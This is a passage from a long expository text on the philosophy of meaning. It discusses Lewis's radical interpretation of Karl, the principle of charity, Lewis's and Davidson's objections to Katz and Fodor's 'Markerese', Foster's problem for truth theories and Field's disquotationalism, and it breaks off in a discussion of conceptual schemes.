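Quine and Davidson also start from different evidence, Quine from stimulations at the sense organs and Davidson from objects and events that the speaker and the interpreter can both see. Davidson gives special weight to sentences with words like "that", because a speaker who says "That is white" while pointing at something connects the sentence directly with an object. His truth theory has to explain how the words of a sentence determine when it is true. A translation manual also works through words, but it only has to produce the right English sentence.

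Davidson draws a milder conclusion from indeterminacy than Quine does. He holds that the successful theories describe a single pattern in what people say and do, and that meaning is whatever these theories have in common. This is a reasonable answer if the theories share a pattern, but it doesn't settle questions on which they disagree, such as whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts.

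### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, took Davidson's title and changed the problem. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, how the parts of his body affect one another, his whole physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis calls these facts P. From P we have to work out three other things:

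- **Ao**: Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed in our language.
- **Ak**: Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed in Karl's language.
- **M**: the truth conditions of Karl's sentences, together with the meanings of their parts.

Ao and Ak give us different information until we know what Karl's sentences mean. In Lewis's Pig Latin example, we might know that Karl believes that snow is white without knowing whether he could express this by "ownsnay isyay itewhay", or know that he accepts that sentence without knowing what he thereby believes.

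Lewis asks a metasemantic question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" The all-knowing interpreter makes the question vivid. Lewis isn't proposing a method for fieldworkers, since nobody could have all of P. He presupposes that two people who were exactly alike physically, in their histories and surroundings as well as their bodies, couldn't differ in what they believe, want or mean. A set of principles that he takes from common sense about people links the physical facts to the facts about belief, desire and meaning. Anything that more or less satisfies these principles counts as a system of beliefs, desires and meanings.

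| Principle | What it constrains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | P and Ao | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards |
| Rationalization | P and Ao | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | He tries to utter a sentence only when its truth condition holds, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | M | Finite and fairly simple rules yield the truth conditions |
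| Manifestation | P and Ak | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | Ao, Ak and M | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of his own. Davidson's interpreter is given some of Ak, namely the sentences that Karl holds true, and works out Karl's beliefs and the truth conditions of his sentences together. Lewis thinks this uses too little evidence, because people also show their beliefs in what they do without speaking, and because language is a social practice in which speakers have expectations of one another. He suspects that Davidson's part of the problem has no definite answer by itself, even if the whole problem does.

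So Lewis prefers the opposite order. Suppose Karl sees a lion and climbs a tree. Even before we consider his language, charity favours the belief that a lion is present, given what he saw, and rationalization favours that belief together with a desire not to be eaten. We then notice that Karl doesn't want to shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, that he comes to believe a lion is present when he hears someone else shout it, and that he believes others are like him in these respects. By the principle of truthfulness, the sentence is true if and only if a lion is present. We fill in Ak last. Since Karl believes that a lion is present, and "Ionlay!" has that truth condition in his language, he believes what "Ionlay!" expresses.

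Lewis matches Karl's sentences with ours only at the end, and on the basis that they have the same truth condition, so his use of English sentences to describe Karl's beliefs is less translational than it looks. This matching requires fairly rich truth conditions. If a truth condition were only a truth value in the actual world, Karl's sentence about snow would match ours about grass. Lewis leaves the kind of truth condition open when he defines M, but he notes that the triangle principle needs a sufficiently rich kind.

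Lewis accepts Quine's point that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts refer to. He also expects some indeterminacy because no interpretation will satisfy all six principles perfectly, and people can balance them differently. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could each satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that there were more principles to find. He calls this a "credo" and offers no argument that the missing principles exist.

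*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) corrects the original problem in one respect by saying that it isn't enough to study Karl alone. Lewis compares Karl with a Texas Instruments 58C calculator, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number in register 17. In a defective 58C, this state can occur without its normal causes and effects. We still say that the number is in register 17, because that is the best interpretation of the state for calculators of this kind. Similarly, Karl may be in a state that counts as believing himself a fool because of the role it plays in most people, even if it plays a different role in him. When it isn't clear which kind something belongs to, Lewis accepts that its attitudes may be indeterminate. This matters for applying his approach to other physical systems, as the philosopher David Chalmers does with AI.

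### Does charity hide mistakes?

Suppose a neighbour of Galileo's says "Il sole gira intorno alla terra", which we would translate as "The sun goes around the earth". An interpreter who aimed only to make as many sentences as possible true would have a reason to take "gira intorno a" to mean "seems to go around". The neighbour would then be right and wouldn't be disagreeing with Galileo. Other sentences with the same phrase might not expose the misreading, since a dog that goes around a fountain also seems to. The main doubt about charity is that it can remove real mistakes and disagreements in this way.

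Lewis thought a crude principle of charity was open to this doubt and proposed a better one. On his version, we should attribute to people the beliefs we would have had with their evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. The neighbour has watched the sun rise and set all his life, and everyone he trusts has told him that the earth stands still. In his position we would probably have believed that the sun goes around the earth, so we should take him to believe it.

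Lewis makes this more exact by requiring a single way of reasoning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs given his. He also requires a common set of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his. He says "roughly" because upbringing can also affect how people reason and what they value. For example, Karl may not have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, and he may have learned to like raw eel.

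Philosophers call a rule of this kind a principle of humanity. Davidson's practice is closer to it than his talk of maximising agreement suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his interpreter as using whatever she knows of a speaker's history and attributing false beliefs to him when that makes more sense of him. She expects few errors about snow falling in front of him, but allows for more about astronomy, where a reasonable person could easily go wrong.

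The revised rule handles the neighbour well, but it requires the interpreter to know what evidence he has had, and in practice she may know very little of it. She also still judges what is reasonable by her own standards. Lewis anticipates this complaint and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The reply is fair, since she has no other standards to use, but a subject who draws conclusions from evidence in a way quite unlike ours is a harder case. Lewis's principles partly define what beliefs are, so if no interpretation came close to satisfying them, he would have to conclude that the subject had no beliefs, even if someone else thought it had very strange ones.

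## Knowing a translation without knowing the meaning

The best-known objection to translational accounts was first made against a theory that Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor published in 1963. Their theory pairs English sentences with formulas in an invented notation. Lewis and Davidson objected that someone could know all of these pairings and still not know what any English sentence means.

### Katz and Fodor's semantics

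Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, wanted to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. They thought grammar explains part of this and semantics has to explain the rest. To find out what the rest is, they imagined an anonymous letter containing a single English sentence. Some recipients speak English. Others don't, but have a complete grammar of English. If the English speakers can all work out something about the sentence that the others can't, semantics has to explain how.

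They find three main abilities of this kind:

- *Ambiguity.* English speakers know that "The bill is large" can be about an invoice or a beak, although its grammatical structure is the same either way. They also know that "The bill is large but need not be paid" isn't about a beak.
- *Anomaly.* They notice that "The paint is silent" is odd and "The paint is wet" isn't.
- *Paraphrase.* They can tell that "Two chairs are in the room" means the same as "There are at least two things in the room and each is a chair".

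Katz and Fodor deliberately leave general knowledge out of their theory, which only has to list the readings that each sentence could have. Shoppers take "Our store sells alligator shoes" to mean shoes made of alligator skin, but "Our store sells horse shoes" to mean shoes for horses, because they know that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. A theory that always chose the right reading would have to include nearly everything people know about the world.

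The theory consists of a dictionary and a set of projection rules, which combine the dictionary entries of the words in a sentence. Their entry for "bachelor" has four senses:

| Semantic markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|
| (Human), (Male) | who has never married |
| (Human), (Male) | young knight serving under another knight's standard |
| (Human) | who has the lowest academic degree |
| (Animal), (Male) | young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season |

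A semantic marker is a symbol for a part of a word's meaning that systematically affects the word's relations to other words. For example, the entries for "aunt" and "uncle" differ only in that the first has (Female) and the second has (Male). A distinguisher covers whatever is peculiar to one sense of a word, and the theory contains no generalizations about it.

The projection rules follow the grammar of the sentence and discard senses that don't fit together. "Light" has one sense with the marker (Color) and another with (Weight). In "The stuff is light enough to carry", the last three words rule out the (Color) sense. A sentence is ambiguous if it is left with two or more readings and anomalous if it is left with none. Sentences with the same reading are paraphrases. Katz later changed the notation, and Pitt's *On Markerese* describes a version in which "male" combines only with words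 for organisms, so "male planet" has no reading.

### Lewis's objection

Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, calls the notation Semantic Markerese, to stress that it is one more language. His objection has roughly these steps:

1. Semantic markers are symbols, so assigning them to an English sentence is translating the sentence into Markerese.
2. Someone can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true.
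3. Someone who doesn't know under what conditions a sentence would be true doesn't know the first thing about its meaning.
4. So someone can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing the first thing about its meaning.

He concludes, "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Bruce Vermazen had made similar criticisms in a review in 1967.

It is easy to miss the second step because the markers look like English words in brackets. Pitt explains that these words are there only as memory aids. We can see what they contribute by replacing them with code numbers in a small invented dictionary, leaving out the distinguishers:

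| Expression | Coded entry |
|---|---|
| "bill" | K1 and K2, or K1 and K3 |
| "invoice" | K1 and K2 |
| "paint" | K4 |
| "is large" | combines with K1 |
| "need not be paid" | combines with K2 |
| "is silent" | combines with K5 |

A reader who knows no English can use the table to work out that "The bill is large" has two readings, that "The bill is large but need not be paid" has one, and that "The paint is silent" has none. She can also work out that "The invoice is large" shares a reading with "The bill is large". She can get all of this right without learning that K2 has to do with debts and K3 with beaks.

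So the mapping can account for the three abilities that Katz and Fodor list without giving her any idea what the sentences are about. Their list also omits the ability to check whether a sentence is true. An English speaker who received the letter "The bill is large" could look at the bill to find out. Katz and Fodor mention that English speakers can answer "What does the letter say?", but they treat this as skill at paraphrase, so the answer is just another sentence.

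Lewis grants that Markerese can substitute for real semantics if we already have an unspoken grasp of it or can state truth conditions for its formulas. But he says translation into Latin might serve just as well. A Latin translation of Maria's "Sta nevicando" would be useful to anyone who reads Latin, but it would not be a theory of what her sentence means.

Pitt defends Katz by rejecting the third step. In his later work, Katz held that the sense of an expression doesn't determine what it refers to. A theory of sense has to explain facts such as synonymy and anomaly, and truth conditions are a separate subject. On this view, Lewis's remark about semantics without truth conditions only states a preference. Pitt adds that markers represent senses the way a logical formula represents a sentence's structure, and that no one expects such a formula to interpret itself.

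This is a fair defence of Katz's aim. Lewis's argument does not show that Katz's theory gives the wrong explanation of ambiguity or anomaly. But if Markerese formulas require interpretation, as Pitt says, someone who has paired Maria's sentence with one of them has not yet interpreted the sentence.

### Davidson's three languages

Davidson's version of the objection, as Lepore retells it, involves three languages. Suppose a book written in French pairs every Italian sentence with an English translation. When Maria says "Sta nevicando", Claire, who reads only French, can look it up and learn that it translates the English sentence "It is snowing", but she still won't know what Maria said.

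The argument is as follows:

1. To know what a book states, a reader has to understand the words that the author uses, but not those that the author only mentions.
2. The author of this book uses French, and only mentions Italian and English sentences.
3. So Claire can know everything the book states without understanding Italian or English.
4. Anyone who knows a theory of what Italian sentences mean should be able to understand them.
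5. So the book doesn't contain such a theory.

The fourth step is Ludwig's requirement for a meaning theory, and it is why he rejects translation manuals. Gareth Evans and John McDowell made much the same complaint in the introduction to a 1970s essay collection. They wanted a theory of a language to state something that would enable anyone who knew it to understand the language, but a person could know a set of pairings without understanding any of the language.

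Davidson's argument is better than Lewis's because it doesn't assume that meaning has anything to do with truth. Katz could deny that truth conditions belong to the theory of sense, but that wouldn't help Claire. To resist Davidson's argument, he would have to say that a theory of meaning needn't enable anyone to understand anything.

The book would be useful to Claire if she knew English, and most real phrasebooks translate into a language their readers know. But Lepore points out that such a reader relies on two things the pairings don't state. She knows that she understands the second language, and she has whatever knowledge enables her to understand its sentences. A theory of meaning was supposed to describe this second kind of knowledge.

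Ludwig also thinks a manual needn't explain how the words of either language contribute to the meaning of a sentence. A manual for our fragment of Italian might contain the rule "Where the Italian has 'non' before the predicate, write 'not' after 'is'." Someone could follow this rule perfectly without realising that "non" turns true sentences into false ones and vice versa, which is what the axiom for "non" in the truth theory states.

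### Church's test

English speakers may find it hard to appreciate Claire's difficulty, because they understand "It is snowing" as soon as they see it, even inside quotation marks. Church's test removes this advantage by translating the whole report into a third language. If the translation is accurate, the French report states the same thing as the English one. So if Claire can know what the French report states without understanding the quoted sentences, their meaning wasn't part of what the English report stated either.

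The test requires the translator to leave quoted sentences untranslated, because these reports are about those particular sentences. Someone translating a novel into French translates the dialogue too, since the reader wants to follow the conversation.

The test also helps to locate what is missing from a translation report. An English speaker who learns that "Sta nevicando" translates "It is snowing" can reason as follows:

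1. "Sta nevicando" in Italian translates "It is snowing" in English.
2. A sentence and its translation are true under the same conditions.
3. "It is snowing" is true in English if and only if it is snowing.
4. So "Sta nevicando" is true in Italian if and only if it is snowing.

The third line is an example of disquotation, the step from quoting a sentence of one's own language to using it. Claire would learn something from the French version, *"It is snowing" est vrai en anglais si et seulement s'il neige*, but in English the line looks too trivial to mention because the same words appear on both sides. It is a T-sentence for English, and an English speaker adds it to the translation report without noticing. Lepore therefore says the principle of disquotation "is not innocent" here. A translationist who relies on it has used a truth condition to explain how translation gives the meaning.

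Adding "true" to a theory doesn't solve the problem if the sentence that gives the meaning stays inside quotation marks. Ludwig discusses a theory, proposed by Greg Ray, whose theorems state that English sentences such as "'La neige est blanche' means that snow is white" are true. Ray then removes the outer quotation marks to state what the French sentence means. Ludwig objects that only people who already understand English can take this step. Someone who read Ray's theory in Japanese could know that the English sentence is true without knowing what it means.

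### Fodor's reply

Fodor stopped working on semantics soon after these attacks, and Lepore, like most philosophers, took this as a concession. But in 1975 Fodor wrote that he saw little difference between giving meanings by translation and giving them by truth conditions. He alluded to Sweeney, a T. S. Eliot character who complains of having to use words: "We're all in Sweeney's boat; we've all gotta use words when we talk." A semantic theory consists of sentences, and its author can't guarantee that every reader will understand them. So Fodor found it "pretty uninteresting" that someone could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing when it would be true.

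This is partly right. If the bystander gives Claire her truth report in English, Claire learns nothing from it, just as she learns nothing from the translation report. If that counts against translation, it seems to count equally against truth conditions.

Lepore and the philosopher Barry Loewer answered Fodor in 1981. According to Lepore's later summary, they thought Fodor had taken Lewis to be saying only that readers must understand the language in which a theory gives its interpretations. That is true, but it is a problem for every semanticist. Lewis's point was that someone can understand a translation report, know that it is true, and still not understand the sentence that the report is about. We can compare what Claire learns in each case:

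| What Claire receives | If it is in English | If it is in French |
|---|---|---|
| The translation report | Nothing | That Maria's Italian sentence translates a certain English one |
| The truth report | Nothing | That Maria's sentence is true if and only if it is snowing |

Fodor's reply is about reports that Claire can't read, whereas the objection is about reports that she can. Of the reports she can read, only the truth report connects Maria's sentence with snow, and Claire can learn this connection without knowing any English. Lepore makes the same point about knowing that "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing. Someone can know this without knowing English, just as we can truly say in English that Galileo said the earth moves even if he knew no English.

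The disagreement depends on what it means to know a theory. Lepore and Loewer assume that knowing a theory means knowing what its sentences state. On that assumption they are right, and Fodor's reply does not address their objection. But someone might instead count as knowing a theory if she had its sentences stored and could apply its rules to them. Then a truth theory and a translation manual would both be collections of formulas, and the difference between using words and mentioning them would matter much less.

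Lepore and Loewer's assumption is clearly right for a theory written for others to read. A person who memorises a chemistry textbook in a language she can't read learns no chemistry from it. The assumption is less obviously right for processes inside a speaker's head, where nobody reads anything, and Fodor and Schiffer later defended translation as an account of those processes.

Even where the answer succeeds, it supports only Lepore's limited claim that knowing truth conditions may be part of what would be enough for understanding a language. Not everyone agrees that Claire's truth report gives her the meaning of Maria's sentence, and Scott Soames has argued that truth theories do no better than translation manuals.

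### Translating first and interpreting afterwards

Translation does no harm if the theorist then interprets the result. Lewis says that the designers of Markerese could make it free of ambiguity and base its grammar on symbolic logic. Truth conditions would then be easier to state for Markerese than for Latin, so a theorist might sensibly translate English into Markerese first and then give truth conditions for the result.

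In the early 1970s, the logician Richard Montague translated a fragment of English into intensional logic, a formal language with symbols for necessity and time, and gave rules for when its formulas are true. One advantage of this approach is that an ambiguous sentence can have a separate formula for each reading. For example, "Every student read a book" has one formula that can be true when the students read different books, and another that is true only if they all read the same book.

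We could treat our fragment of Italian in the same way. The translation rules might pair "Venezia brucia" with the formula B(v), and the interpretation rules might state that B(v) is true if and only if Venice is burning. Together, the rules imply that "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning, a conclusion that doesn't mention the formula. Davidson's objection therefore applies only to someone who knows the translation rules but not how to interpret the formulas. In another paper, Montague did without the intermediate language and interpreted a fragment of English directly.

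But the second stage has to state truth conditions, and in 1983 Lepore argued that much of formal semantics doesn't quite do so. Logicians often define truth relative to a model, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. "Venezia brucia" is true in a model if and only if the object assigned to "Venezia" belongs to the set assigned to "brucia". For example, the sentence is true in a model that assigns the number 3 to "Venezia" and the set of odd numbers to "brucia", but false if the model assigns 4 to "Venezia" instead.

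Someone could know this rule for every possible model without knowing that "Venezia brucia" has anything to do with Venice or fire. She would know how the sentence's truth value depends on what its words stand for, but not what they stand for in Italian. The theorist has to add that in the model that fits Italian, "Venezia" stands for Venice and "brucia" for the set of burning things. These additions serve the same purpose as the axioms for the two words in our truth theory, and they do so by using the words "Venice" and "burning".

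Lewis's own theory belongs to this tradition. He assigns each sentence an intension, a function that gives a truth value for every combination of possible world, time, place, speaker and other circumstances. If he tells us that a sentence's intension gives the value true in exactly the circumstances where it is snowing, we know when the sentence is true. But if he only calls it "intension 12", we learn no more about the sentence's meaning than we learn about the meaning of "bill" by looking it up in the coded dictionary and finding K2.

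## Whether truth-conditional interpretation depends on translation

Lepore and Loewer's answer to Fodor assumes that Claire learns what Maria's sentence means when she learns that it is true if and only if it is snowing. But a T-sentence can be true without giving the meaning, as in an example of Davidson's:

- "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

Someone who learned English from T-sentences like this would think that skiers spend the winter talking about lawns.

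The example didn't trouble Davidson in 1967. He wrote that a T-sentence helps to give the meaning of a sentence by "adding one more brush-stroke to the picture", and that it takes the whole theory to complete it. He found it hard to see how the T-sentence about grass could belong to a theory that was right about every other sentence. The axioms behind it would probably give false results elsewhere, as would the axioms on which "Venezia" referred to Florence.

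### Foster's altered theory

In 1976 Foster pointed out that a theorist can get misleading T-sentences without making any of them false. She leaves the names alone and adds something true to the axioms for the predicates. In our fragment of Italian, she could replace axioms 3 and 4 with these:

- **3\*.** "Brucia" applies to a thing if and only if it is burning and grass is green.
- **4\*.** "Trema" applies to a thing if and only if it is shaking and grass is green.

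The derivation for "Venezia brucia" then goes as follows:

| Line | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if "brucia" applies to what "Venezia" refers to. | Axiom 6 |
| 2 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if "brucia" applies to Venice. | Line 1, axiom 1 |
| 3 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning and grass is green. | Line 2, axiom 3\* |

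Since grass is green, the things that are burning are exactly the things that are burning while grass is green. So axiom 3\* is true if axiom 3 is, and 4\* is true if axiom 4 is. The other five axioms are unchanged, and only truths follow from true axioms, so the altered theory has no false theorems. But every sentence of the fragment contains "brucia" or "trema", so every T-sentence derived in this way has something about grass on its right side, and none gives the meaning of an Italian sentence.

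Davidson's appeal to the whole theory doesn't help here, because the altered theory, like the original, derives its T-sentences from axioms about recurring words and assigns every sentence the correct truth value.

His later requirement that T-sentences hold as laws rules out this version. Grass turns brown in a drought, so if Venice caught fire during one, "Venezia brucia" would be false under the altered T-sentence, though every Italian who saw the smoke would hold it true. But the theorist can replace "grass is green" with "17 is a prime number". Since 17 is prime in all circumstances, the new T-sentences hold in exactly the same circumstances as the original ones. Soames (1992), in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, makes the point with a theorem on which "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete.

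An interpreter in the field would leave prime numbers out, because nothing Maria does suggests that she is talking about them. Suppose interpreters who reason this way always arrive at the original seven axioms. Foster next argued that knowing even these isn't enough to understand Italian. Imagine that the tourist who stood next to Massimo learns all seven. He correctly believes that "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning. He also wrongly believes that it means that Venice is burning and 17 is a prime number. These beliefs are consistent, since he knows that 17 is prime. Soames notes that even without the false belief, the tourist wouldn't understand Italian if he couldn't decide between the two meanings and were equally undecided about every other sentence.

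In many situations this would do him no harm. If Maria ran into the hotel shouting "Venezia brucia!", he would learn that Venice was burning and could leave with everyone else. He would go wrong later, when he reported what she had said. Knowing a sentence's truth condition is enough to learn about the world from someone who utters it, but reporting what that person said or believes requires finer distinctions than truth conditions provide, as the case of John and the renates showed.

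### What the interpreter has to know

Davidson's reply to Foster was that the interpreter needs to know more than the T-sentences. She needs to know that some truth theory for the language, meeting the proper constraints, states what her axioms state. The constraints are supposed to guarantee that the theory has interpretive T-sentences. Soames sets out how this knowledge might lead to the meaning of a sentence. For "Venezia brucia", the steps are roughly these:

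1. Some truth theory of the right kind states what the seven axioms state.
2. What the axioms state entails that "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning.
3. So the theory has a T-sentence that states this.
4. Because the theory is of the right kind, the right side of that T-sentence means the same as "Venezia brucia".
5. The right side states that Venice is burning.
6. So "Venezia brucia" means that Venice is burning.

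Soames finds two gaps, one of which is between the second step and the third. What a sentence states may entail something that doesn't follow from the sentence by logic. For example, Cicero and Tully were the same man, so on some views of names "Cicero admires Tully" states something which entails that somebody admires himself, though no rule of logic leads from that sentence to "Somebody admires himself."

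The other gap is at step 4. A truth theory entails many T-sentences for each sentence. For example, the original axioms and ordinary logic also entail that "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning and whatever is burning is burning. The tourist may know that one of these theorems has a translation on its right side without knowing which one does.

Repairing the gaps wouldn't answer Soames's main complaint, which is that the argument doesn't depend on the notion of truth. If we replace "is true" with "is false" throughout the theory, it entails that "Venezia brucia" is false if and only if Venice is burning. This is wrong, but its right side still translates the Italian sentence, and that is all the last three steps require. Soames concludes that the truth theory is at best a handy device for producing translations. He later argued more bluntly that such theories give us no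 more than a translation manual does.

The linguist and philosopher James Higginbotham suggested another way to pick out the right T-sentences. Italians expect one another, simply as speakers of Italian, to know that "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning. They don't expect one another, as speakers, to know facts about prime numbers. Soames allows that someone who knew exactly which T-sentences speakers are expected to know might be able to work out what the sentences mean. But he thinks a theorist could find those T-sentences just as well by translating each Italian sentence into English and writing "is true if and only if" between the sentence and its translation.

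### Lepore and Ludwig's defence

Lepore and Ludwig agree with Foster that a truth theory by itself doesn't give the meanings of sentences. On their view, a meaning theory is a body of knowledge *about* a truth theory. In Ludwig's version, someone who wants to understand Italian in this way has to know five things:

1. what the axioms are;
2. what each axiom states;
3. that the axioms are interpretive, which means that the English expression used in each one translates the Italian expression it is about;
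4. the rules of inference;
5. which derivations are canonical.

A canonical derivation uses only a few rules, which apply a general axiom to a particular case or replace one expression with another that the axioms match with it. It ends with a T-sentence that has no words like "true" or "refers" on its right side. The derivation for "Venezia brucia e Firenze non trema" was of roughly this kind. These rules don't allow the interpreter to add "and whatever is burning is burning" at the end, which closes the gap at Soames's fourth step. Ludwig then adds a rule that lets the interpreter infer, from a canonical T-sentence, the corresponding statement with "means that" in place of "is true if and only if".

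Axiom 3\* isn't interpretive, because "is burning and grass is green" doesn't translate "brucia". An axiom about prime numbers isn't interpretive for the same reason. The tourist knows that Axiom 3 is interpretive, so he can conclude that "Venezia brucia" means that Venice is burning.

Miguel Hoeltje objected that the second item on the list is too weak. Suppose someone has written the truth theory in Serbian, and the tourist learns in English what each axiom states as a whole. He may still not know which Serbian word means "name" and which means "if and only if", so he can't follow the derivations. Ludwig replies that the tourist should also know the grammar of the language in which the theory is written, and could then match the parts of each axiom with the parts of its English version. This seems right, but it requires the tourist to learn some Serbian before he can use the theory to learn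 Italian.

The defence also partly answers Soames's trick with "is false". After the replacement, the axiom for "e" makes a sentence with "e" in the middle false if and only if both halves are false. This is how "or" works, whereas a sentence with "and" is false if even one half is. Someone who used the altered theory would therefore get the correct meaning of "Venezia brucia e Firenze trema" but be mistaken about what "e" contributes to it. An interpreter doesn't need truth to get the correct sentence onto the right-hand side, but does need it to understand how "e" affects the sentences it joins.

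### What the defence concedes

Ludwig defines an interpretive axiom as one whose English expression *translates* the Italian expression. Davidson had removed translation from Convention T, but Ludwig's definition brings it back as something the interpreter has to know about her theory. Davidson hoped that a theory that passed the tests of radical interpretation, including charity, would turn out to be interpretive. Ludwig thinks behavioural evidence cannot guarantee this.

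Ludwig makes a second concession, which applies even to statements with "means that". Suppose propositions exist, and we name the proposition that it is snowing "Bob". Then "'Sta nevicando' means Bob" picks out the right proposition, but nobody could learn from it what Maria said. "'Sta nevicando' means that it is snowing" does help us, and Ludwig argues that this is because we understand the words "it is snowing" and know that they mean the same as Maria's sentence. An interpreter has to start with a language she understands. He says this is what remains of the charge that a translation theory could replace a truth theory.

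Lepore and Ludwig (2006), in *Ontology in the Theory of Meaning*, had already made a similar argument at greater length. They write a small theory that assigns a meaning to every expression, then replace the names of the meanings with unhelpful ones. "Brutus" names the meaning of "is ambitious", "Antony" that of "not", and "Portia" that of "for all". The theory still assigns the correct meaning to every sentence. For example, it entails that "Caesar is not ambitious" means the value of Antony given the value of Brutus given Caesar. The theory had seemed informative under the original names only because the theorist had chosen English expressions that readers could recognise as translations. Lepore and Ludwig then write a six-line translation theory for a fragment of French, and grant that it gives an English speaker as much information as the theory that assigned meanings.

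So the two accounts are closer than the case of Claire suggested. A reader who has a manual from Italian into English, understands English, and knows that the pairs match in meaning has nearly everything Ludwig's interpreter has, but lacks an explicit account of how each word affects the truth of the sentences that contain it. The manual alone still wouldn't help Claire, however, whereas anyone who knows what the axioms state must understand some words for burning and shaking.

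Soames instead responds to Foster's objection by giving up the requirement that a theory of meaning enable anyone to understand the language. His own theory would describe the proposition each sentence expresses. For "Someone loves Nixon", this is an ordered pair made up of the property of being sometimes true and a function that takes each person to the proposition that he or she loves Nixon. Soames agrees that a person could know this without understanding the sentence. He accepts this result because he thinks our knowledge that "Someone loves Nixon" means that someone loves Nixon often depends on our already understanding the sentence, and so can't explain that understanding. On this view, the theory of meaning and the theory of understanding are separate subjects, much as they were for Katz.

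Pietroski argues in *Fostering Liars* that Foster's objection and the liar paradox are together fatal to Davidson's proposal. Foster showed that there are too many true theories for a language. If the language contains its own word for "true", it is hard to see how there could be even one. An interpreter might still insist that "Questa frase non è vera" means that this sentence is not true, on the ground that the axioms behind the derivation are interpretive, whether or not they can all be true. That would be sensible, but she would then be relying on translation alone.

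### Translate first, then disquote

Lepore and Ludwig's interpreter needs translation to get from truth conditions to meanings. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in the 1990s for a more basic dependence, in which truth conditions themselves come from translation.

Field starts from a disquotational view of truth. If I call "Snow is white" true, I commit myself to no more than if I say that snow is white. We need the word "true" when we can't repeat the sentences themselves. For example, "Everything Maria said on Saturday was true" covers all her remarks, including those we have forgotten. On this view, "true" doesn't name a relation between language and the world that a theory of meaning could use to explain anything.

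Disquotation works only on sentences the speaker understands. I can go from "'It is snowing' is true" to "It is snowing" and back because I know how to use "It is snowing". If I don't understand Maria's sentence "Sta nevicando", removing the quotation marks leaves me with an Italian sentence I can't use. So "true" in its basic sense applies to sentences as I understand them. To extend it to Maria's sentence, I pair hers with one of mine and disquote mine. Calling her sentence true then means saying that it translates as "It is snowing", and that it is snowing.

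This is the four-line argument that an English speaker used to get from the translation report to the truth report. Lepore counted its third line, the T-sentence for "It is snowing", as a fact about English. Field considers that line trivial, as one should expect with a word like "true". On his reading, only the line about translation gives any information about Maria's language.

Most people would say that if English speakers had used "snow" to mean rain, "It is snowing" would have been true on rainy days. That makes the truth condition depend on how people use the words, so it looks like a fact about English. In Field's basic sense of "true", the sentence would still have been true only on snowy days, because he is asking about the sentence as he actually understands it. He can recover the ordinary answer by translating the imagined speakers' sentence as "It is raining". The ordinary use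 of "true" fits Lepore's reading better, though Field can say that we translate so quickly that we don't notice it.

Sentences whose truth depends on who utters them cause more trouble. Suppose Maria says "Sono stanca", and a translation manual gives "I am tired". If the interpreter disquotes that, she concludes that she herself is tired. She should have used "Maria is tired", but this doesn't translate the Italian sentence, and the reason to choose it is that a speaker who says "sono stanca" is talking about herself. A truth theory has an axiom to that effect. Disquotationalists have generally regarded this as a detail that a clever adjustment can fix. Heck, in *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence*, argues that the problem is one of principle and that repairs based on translation can't succeed. If so, the interpreter needs some knowledge of truth conditions before she can find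 the sentence to disquote.

The best-known argument for taking truth conditions more seriously concerns success in action. Maria believes that the last train leaves at nine, gets to the station at a quarter to, and is home by ten. Massimo believes that it leaves at half past nine, and misses it. It seems natural to say that Maria got home because her belief was true. More generally, people with true beliefs about how to get what they want tend to get it. This connection doesn't seem to depend on anyone's translation manual, since Maria would have caught her train even if no English speaker had ever heard of her.

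Field answers that the explanation of Maria's success doesn't need the word "true". She believed the last train left at nine, so she arrived before nine, and the last train did leave at nine. If she had believed it left at ten, and it had left at ten, we could have given a similar explanation. There are too many such explanations to list, so we state them all together by saying that true beliefs lead to success. "True" has the same use here as in "Everything Maria said on Saturday was true".

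The answer works for the word, but it leaves "believed that the last train left at nine" in the explanation. If attributing this belief just means matching some state of Maria's with an English sentence, something about her state must make the match useful for predicting when she catches trains. Field can say, without calling the state true, that states of this kind normally arise in her when timetables show nine o'clock and normally make her turn up before nine. His opponent will reply that she has always used "truth condition" to mean a systematic connection like this one between Maria's states and the times of trains, which a French or Chinese observer would find just as we do. That reply is plausible for beliefs about train times. Whether Maria's beliefs about prime numbers or justice have such connections is much less clear, and Field doesn't need them to.

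### Largely true but not translatable

If we can call a sentence true only through a translation, it is doubtful whether we can make sense of a whole language of true sentences that we can't translate. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of such a language, although he doesn't share Field's view of truth. He rejects the idea that different peoples or periods have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience, and that what is real in one scheme may not be real in another.

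He notes that people who believe this usually explain the exotic scheme in familiar terms. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English can't "be calibrated", and used English to convey what Hopi sentences say. For a scheme that really was beyond our understanding, Davidson argues roughly as follows:

1. Speakers whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme. So a scheme entirely different from ours would need a language that we couldn't translate.
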